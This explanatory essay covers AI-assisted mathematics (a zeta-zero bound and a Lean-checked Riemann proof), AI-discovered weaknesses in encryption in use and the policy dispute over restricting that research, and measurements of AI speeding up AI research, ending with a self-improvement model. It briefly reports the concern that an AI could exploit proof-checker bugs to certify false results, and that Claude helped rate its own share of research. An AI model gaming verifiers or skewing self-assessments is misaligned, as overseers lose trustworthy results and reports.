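The central step is an inequality that uses two totals to find a minimum number of nonzero parts in a mathematical object. For example, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, at least 8² ÷ 10 = 6.4 of them must be nonzero, so at least seven are. Claude applied an inequality of this type to an object in which zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off it contribute negatively. Anthropic's mathematicians thought the unusual move was to treat both kinds of zero together, since the two totals did not surprise specialists.

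Claude's subagents then searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did so, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Another staff member worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check.

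Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least 34.7% of the zeros lie on the line. Conrey raised that bound to 40.8% in 1989, and Kyle Pratt and three colleagues raised it to 41.6% in 2020. After those gains of about seven percentage points in 46 years, Claude raised the bound by another 25.6 points in two sessions.

Anthropic did not expect the new techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

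### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October result came first. Since 1958, mathematicians had only slightly refined their bounds on how close the zeros can come to the edges of the strip, and they could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that OpenAI's proof shows every zero lies within 3/8 of the middle line. This limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 10^38 primes below 10^40. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October result guarantees that the estimate is correct to within about 10^35, while the full hypothesis guarantees it to within about 10^20.

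Alpöge chose the problem himself and had been working with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to the proof on 16 November, 41 days later. By Alpöge's account, he had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting and steered the search towards a similar situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

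The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the hypothesis, for finite number systems. To bound the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated M times, there can be at most d/M solutions, so a larger M gives a better bound.

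Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge and Claude replaced the derivatives with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as one more repeat. Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts for primes up to x, and a simplified calculation shows why that length works. Let R be the error in the prime count, and suppose that a chain of m lifts proves m × R ≤ x + m². A longer chain multiplies R by more, but it also adds a larger m² to the bound. Dividing by m gives R ≤ x/m + m. The right-hand side is smallest when m = √x, where it equals 2√x. The Riemann hypothesis predicts an error of about √x.

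Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a written paper. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The same code also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before Alpöge's release:

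- The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that exact statement, and not a subtly easier one. Two independent tools compared them and found a match.
- The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, in case the kernel had a bug.

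Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the theorems and found no errors. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics doesn't require a laboratory, so most of the limits on Amodei's list hardly apply. Many attempts can also run in parallel. Claude's 650 failed ideas used only computing time, while testing as many failed drug candidates would have taken years of laboratory work.

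Running many attempts helps little, however, unless something can pick out the good ones. If a model's proofs are correct once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one correct proof in 5,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. A person would have to read thousands of plausible failures to find it, but a proof checker can reject them automatically. *Formal verification*, in which a computer program such as Lean checks a proof step by step, therefore makes it possible to get reliable theorems from an unreliable model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that uses this method. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

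Until recently, formal verification was too slow for this. Teams of volunteers spent months or years translating a known proof into Lean. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that few theorems in the theory of computing had formal proofs because of a very large *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. By then AI was already speeding up formalization in other areas. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes work on proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. People had been planning the 8-dimensional formalization since 2024 and had completed part of it, and an AI system helped finish it in five days. The 24-dimensional proof, at more than 200,000 lines, took two weeks. Nature's *Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days*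 (2026) reported a 13-million-line formal proof of Andrew Wiles's theorem. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof seven weeks later.

A proof checker confirms only that the code proves the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means. VentureBeat notes that, for VP and VNP, Anthropic left that judgement to AI readers. A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes release.

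Bugs in the kernel are another risk, and past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to "prove" something false. But by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. The checks on the Riemann proof also reduced this risk, since two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

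### A theory of gravity without a test

On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have wanted one for about a century, because general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, conflicts with quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and used roughly 400 million tokens, VentureBeat reports. That is about 13 times as many as the zeta bound took.

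The proposal covers space without matter and builds the theory from intersecting light cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in space and time. According to the preprint, the theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for black hole entropy. Any correct theory must do both, but a wrong one might too. For example, string theory and loop quantum gravity, which are rivals, both reproduce the entropy formula for some black holes.

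Lean could in principle confirm that Chandrasekaran's conclusions follow from his assumptions, but not that nature obeys those assumptions. Physicists need measurements to test that, and the effects become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle accelerator reaches. More tokens would not supply the missing data, and lack of data is one of the limits on Amodei's list. Physicists were still disputing the preprint at the end of November.

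Another November result, in physics, falls between the two cases. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and GPT-6 Astra worked on defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of separate points instead of in continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy, the model did most of the detailed proof work, and Lean checked parts of it. The mathematical steps could advance as quickly as those in number theory. Craig considers the result an answer in principle more than in practice.

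### Were these centuries of progress?

The zeta bound seems to measure the speed-up directly, since people and a machine worked on the same number. From 1974 to 2020, people gained 6.9 percentage points in 46 years. At that pace, the 25.6 points that Claude added would have taken about 170 years. From 1989 to 2020, people gained only 0.8 points in 31 years, and at that pace Claude's gain would have taken about a thousand years.

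Neither figure means much. People had been refining one family of methods that was close to exhausted, and Claude combined papers from a different line of research. A human specialist who noticed that combination would have made the same advance. In November, only three months after the August result, the Riemann proof raised the share to 100%, which would count as centuries more progress by this measure.

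The age of a problem is also a poor measure of how much work its proof replaced. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but most of that time went into making the tools the proof uses. After a first look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seems to use the full power of the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and other fields that mathematicians have been building since the 1960s.

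It is fairer to measure the speed-up against when the proof would otherwise have arrived. Mowshowitz reports that as late as July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Nine years of progress in 41 days would be an 80-fold speed-up. That figure is rough, because many forecasters had not updated their predictions recently, and those who had were already counting on help from AI, so people alone might have needed much longer. It also comes from a single problem, which everyone noticed because it was solved. P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was still open in early December.

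People's contributions varied between results. They contributed least to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For the zeta bound, Sumner supplied a target and persistence. Most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta coverage that Torres summarises. Even then, the models drew on literature written by people. OpenAI's October proof relied partly on techniques from Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, and Tao (2026) traces Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results to an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

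The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, goes further and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He is right that Alpöge's direction shaped the result, but nobody has published a comparable attempt without an expert, so the evidence doesn't establish that AI could not have done it alone. If Marcus is right, the supply of mathematicians as good as Alpöge limits the speed-up on the hardest problems. In Jones's model, the automation share in mathematics would then be high but below 100%.

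### Proof and understanding

Mathematicians value a famous problem partly for the methods they invent while trying to solve it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as an example. He wrote that a solution would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and meteorologists already know well what their simulations can and cannot do. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and thought a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. A theorem proved this way adds less to the field than it would have if a human research programme had led to it.

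The three results that Alpöge and his collaborators announced on 20 November show that mathematicians can have a proof without understanding it. Tao listed the results from best understood to least. The first was a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The second, the Navier–Stokes proof, had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof existed only as code. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called this a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take a little over eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

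The gap began to narrow almost at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same theorems, and Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein was also writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

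Other results took less time to absorb. Specialists worked through OpenAI's weaker Riemann result within two weeks and found that it linked well-known ideas in a surprising way. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But Aaronson expects that explaining and reconstructing the ideas in the full Riemann proof will take years, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". AI can shorten a proof and draft a guide to it, but a person still has to learn the material.

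Whether this delay means that mathematics has advanced more slowly depends on what mathematics is for. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so by their definition the Lean code does not yet count as one. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, observes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people could rarely do one without the other. Since machines have broken that link, he proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs.

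De Toffoli and Duede's definition describes well what mathematicians want from their work, but many uses of a theorem require only that it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, whose guarantee assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's proof supplied the missing guarantee as soon as the checks finished, before anyone could explain the argument. New algorithms depend even less on understanding, because a computer can run one that nobody can explain, including one for attacking the encryption that protects the internet.

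## The encryption weaknesses found in late 2026

In the first days of December 2026, the US government and two AI companies disclosed that AI research had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, and nobody had needed a new kind of computer or a stolen key to find them. Attackers and their motives had not changed, but this encryption was weaker than security planners had assumed. Within days, large companies brought forward by years a change they had expected to make slowly.

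### Why encryption depends on hard problems

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though strangers may be listening. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, calls them mathematical puzzles. Similar puzzles are also used for digital signatures, which show that a software update comes from its maker.

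Multiplication is the textbook example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly. Someone who knows only the product could look for the primes by trying every possible divisor, but this could take up to 10^300 attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that is about 10^282 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Mathematicians have found much faster methods, so users have had to choose larger numbers. A puzzle's difficulty depends on the best known method for solving it, so a better method simultaneously weakens every system that relies on the puzzle.

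Nobody has proved that any of these puzzles is hard. Cryptographers trust them because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed. Those failures become weaker evidence once machines can put in far more effort than human experts have. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption about hardness, had stood for 27 years when AI refuted it in October.

The planned replacements for today's public-key systems were designed to resist quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the puzzles behind the most widely used systems. No such machine exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three *post-quantum standards* in August 2024. They run on ordinary computers but rely on different puzzles. Two of the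 three use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location in such a lattice seems to be very hard.

### What the companies found and what they withheld

The first published findings came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a further post-quantum standard. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES that scrambles data seven times instead of the usual ten or more. AES is the most common cipher for scrambling data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

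The later findings did concern systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI made them separately while testing unreleased models, and both privately warned the US government, though they have not said exactly when. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites an anonymous source who said Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October. This suggests that officials knew of the problem weeks before the public did.

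On 30 November, Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice puzzles. This caused confusion two days later, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects secret US networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster switch the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026,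 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's lattice paper. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

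Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies first described the findings in their own words. Together, the announcements established the following:

- **Disclosed:** The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not programming errors that a software patch could fix. Both companies restricted access to the findings and tightened the security around their most capable models.
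- **Withheld:** Neither company named the algorithms, described its methods or gave exact dates. They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.
- **Unaffected, according to the companies:** NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

NIST had also said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this statement seems to refer to Anthropic's published lattice research and not to the secret findings. Public assurance about the secret findings therefore comes mainly from the companies that found the weaknesses, although the NSA's advice to adopt the new standards supports it.

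Cryptographers call a system broken once someone finds an attack faster than its designers intended, even if the attack would still take too long to be practical. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

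### Sixty hours and twenty-five years

Because the companies have kept the dates secret, it is impossible to say how fast the models found the weaknesses. The July findings are the nearest public comparison. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours. That single success gives little indication of how many attempts on other systems failed, but even several months of such attempts would be short compared with the time it takes to replace a standard.

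SHA-1 shows how long a replacement can take. It reduces a file of any size to a 160-bit fingerprint, and signatures that use it are secure only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by chance should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method that needed only 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. A stronger family of methods, SHA-2, was already available, so nobody had to invent a replacement.

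The switch still took decades. NIST told US agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, and later moved the deadline to the end of 2013. In February 2017, twelve years after Wang's announcement, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. In 2022 NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for removing SHA-1 from the remaining systems, nearly 26 years after the announcement.

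The official timetables for post-quantum cryptography are shorter, but they still run for years. President Trump's June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NCSC did not change its dates after the discovery, but Whitehouse said the dates were not optional.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Claude's attack on HAWK | About 60 hours |
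| Anthropic and OpenAI switching their own systems | Up to 7 months, to mid-2027 |
| Britain switching its highest-priority systems | 4 years, to the end of 2030 |
| US agencies switching their most important systems | About 4 years for exchanging keys, to 2030, and 5 for signatures, to 2031 |
| NIST developing the first post-quantum standards | 8 years, 2016 to 2024 |
| US agencies finishing the whole switch | About 9 years, to 2035 |
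| US agencies removing SHA-1 | Nearly 26 years, 2005 to 2030 |

In the four years before the British deadline, a model could complete almost 600 projects of 60 hours each, one after another. Faster research could also shorten the time between finding a theoretical weakness and carrying out a practical attack. That took twelve years for SHA-1, and would take about fourteen months at ten times the human pace. It would probably take longer in practice, because part of the twelve years was spent waiting for computing power to become cheap enough, and better mathematics only partly makes up for expensive computing.

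Replacement is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and many cars, satellites and industrial controllers contain chips that nobody can update remotely. The NSA warned that organisations that buy equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware. Soghoian, by contrast, fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down.

Where a few companies control most of the software, the change can go much faster. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. The remaining systems are likely to be harder to change, and as in Jones's model of research, the last few tasks can determine how long the whole process takes.

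The new encryption standards may also need to be replaced. Anthropic's lattice paper did not endanger them in practice, since the attack would need quantum computers larger than anyone knows how to build. But the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the two lattice-based standards use. Human cryptographers have spent less time studying lattice problems than the problems behind the older encryption, and AI has only begun to attack them.

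For this reason, security agencies now stress *cryptographic agility*, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system around them. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is "developing more quickly than we are used to". An organisation with this ability can respond to the next discovery in weeks or months, while one that only swaps one fixed algorithm for another will have to repeat the whole process.

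### Recorded now, read later

Switching to new encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. An intelligence service can copy encrypted traffic today, store it and wait for a way to decrypt it. The NSA said adversaries were already doing this. The sender can't recall the copies or encrypt them again.

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to switch, and z the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If

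x + y > z

some of the data will become readable while it still matters.

Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years, it needs 4 years to switch, and an attack becomes practical in 10. Then x + y is 24, which is more than 10. A record the hospital sends today loses the last 10 of its 20 years of privacy. One it sends just before the switch must stay private until year 24, so it loses 14. Switching today would not protect records that someone had already copied.

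Before December, planners mostly estimated z by asking when someone would build a large quantum computer. They could follow hardware progress and expect some warning. A mathematical discovery can reduce z overnight, and the attacker does not have to announce it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI, not quantum computers, could force the overhaul of internet encryption. Whitehouse likewise rejected the argument that organisations could delay because quantum computers might never arrive.

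Signatures carry less of this risk, because someone who learns to forge them in 2035 can't use a forgery to install false software in 2027. That difference fits the US timetable, which sets the deadline for key exchange a year before the one for signatures.

### Whether to slow the research

By early December, the NSA was trying to control the research as well as its publication. According to Reuters' two anonymous sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, and Google's work had come to a near standstill in November. The NSA was also considering three rules:

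- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.
- The agency would get a first look at significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. On 8 December, the NSA denied reports that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

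There is a clear case for restriction, because a published attack would help everyone who had stored other people's encrypted data, while defenders would need years to replace their systems. On the a16z podcast, Altman supported the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that officials should decide who sees such findings and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this case. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes being cautious about publishing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. She argues that modern cryptography is strong because researchers have attacked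 it openly for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that commercial interest.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article approvingly in their joint statement. That is consistent with Altman's remarks, since a government can decide who reads a finding without stopping the work that produces it. A pause stops the work itself, which prevents the companies from finding other weaknesses before an adversary does, including any in the replacements. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing new ones. His exception was the case where AI solves all the hard problems that public-key encryption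 could be based on.

A pause offers less protection the sooner others could make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That would be about two thirds of the lead, but this probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic did not stop developing its models in general and may restart the research with stronger ones. Still, Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry leaders and independent experts also say that research controls would harm national security.

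In the 1990s the US government tried similar controls on the use and export of strong encryption programs, but they eventually failed. Those programs were already spreading, whereas only a small group knows the details of the 2026 findings. Secrecy about a particular attack can therefore work for a while, and it helps defenders most if they use that time to switch to other encryption.

Secrecy also makes the switch harder to plan, because an organisation that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He wants NIST to be in charge of the announcements instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. He also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies reported them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but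 only people with access to classified records could say whether another government had made it first and kept it secret.

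## AI research carried out by AI

An improvement in AI itself can advance every field, whereas the proofs and the attacks on ciphers each advanced only one. If a developer halves the computing power that a machine researcher needs, the same data centre can run twice as many, and they can work on medicine, on cryptography or on the next improvement to AI. The companies that do this work employ a tiny share of the world's researchers, but their results determine how much research effort is available to every other field. This is one reason research effort grows so much faster in MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario than in their conservative one.

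AI developers call this process *recursive self-improvement*. In 2026 several of them tried to measure how far it had gone.

### What the measurements found

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

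More detailed figures followed on 18 November. OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents by how long a person would have needed to do them, and estimated how often the agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

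OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. As researchers learn which tasks an agent can handle, they will hand over more of those, and the success rate will rise even if the agent is no better. The word "intern" also needs qualifying, because a month after the announcement, agents still failed to finish about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon or a working day unless somebody stepped in.

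Anthropic instead measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude *led*, meaning that the model completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weighted the tasks by how long they would take a person, but Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

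METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure whether the work AI does at Anthropic was making the company's models improve faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

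That is the best public evidence of a speed-up in AI research, but it is uncertain. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to work with vaguer goals. METR also had no control group, because it could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

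Anthropic's own account had been more guarded. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

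Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

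The two statements may be compatible. An index includes a gain only after a model is finished, so work that AI sped up in the autumn would not have counted in October. But the measured trend at Google DeepMind is flat for now, and a measured trend is stronger evidence than an executive's remark about a product.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that the workload figures hardly measure. Their *TasteVal* consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the participant makes these decisions and the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. They recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, and the efficiency of AI models on the test had doubled about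 every three months since December 2025.

People inside the companies still say the agents lack research taste. OpenAI's interviewees complained of poor judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. They also said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. TasteVal's eight tasks, each with a definite end, are a small sample of what a research director does in a year, so the results do not refute the complaint. They do make it seem less likely that research judgement will always be exclusive to humans.

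### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Use of coding agents at OpenAI has grown far faster than any published index of AI capability. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the value of the agents' work at list prices. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, partly because writing code is only one step. OpenAI's September post divides research into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the experiment, building the code and data, running it, analysing the result and communicating it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with three for writing code, four for waiting on training runs and three for everything else. If agents write nearly all the code and do it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 4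 + 3 = 7.3 weeks, which makes the research about 1.4 times as fast.

The agents also work mostly on the phases that were easiest to hand over. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output at OpenAI through August, and Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Jones's model predicts for research in general.

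Some of the additional code would also never have been written without agents. When an experiment takes a researcher ten minutes instead of two days, the researcher tries ideas that did not seem worth two days, and most of those are worse than the ideas the researcher already planned to try. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so even that increase is not entirely due to agents.

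### The feedback loop

Doubling the pace at one company falls far short of an intelligence explosion. Whether it could lead to one depends on how much the improved AI speeds up further AI research. Forethought has published the most explicit models of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster with no additional hardware. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms and training data.

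The starting point is a system that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that 30 copies replace each human researcher and that each is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so that the company suddenly has 900 times as much research labour. From then on, the model runs in a loop:

1. AI researchers make the software more efficient.
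2. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or faster ones. Twice the efficiency gives twice the research labour.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find than the last.

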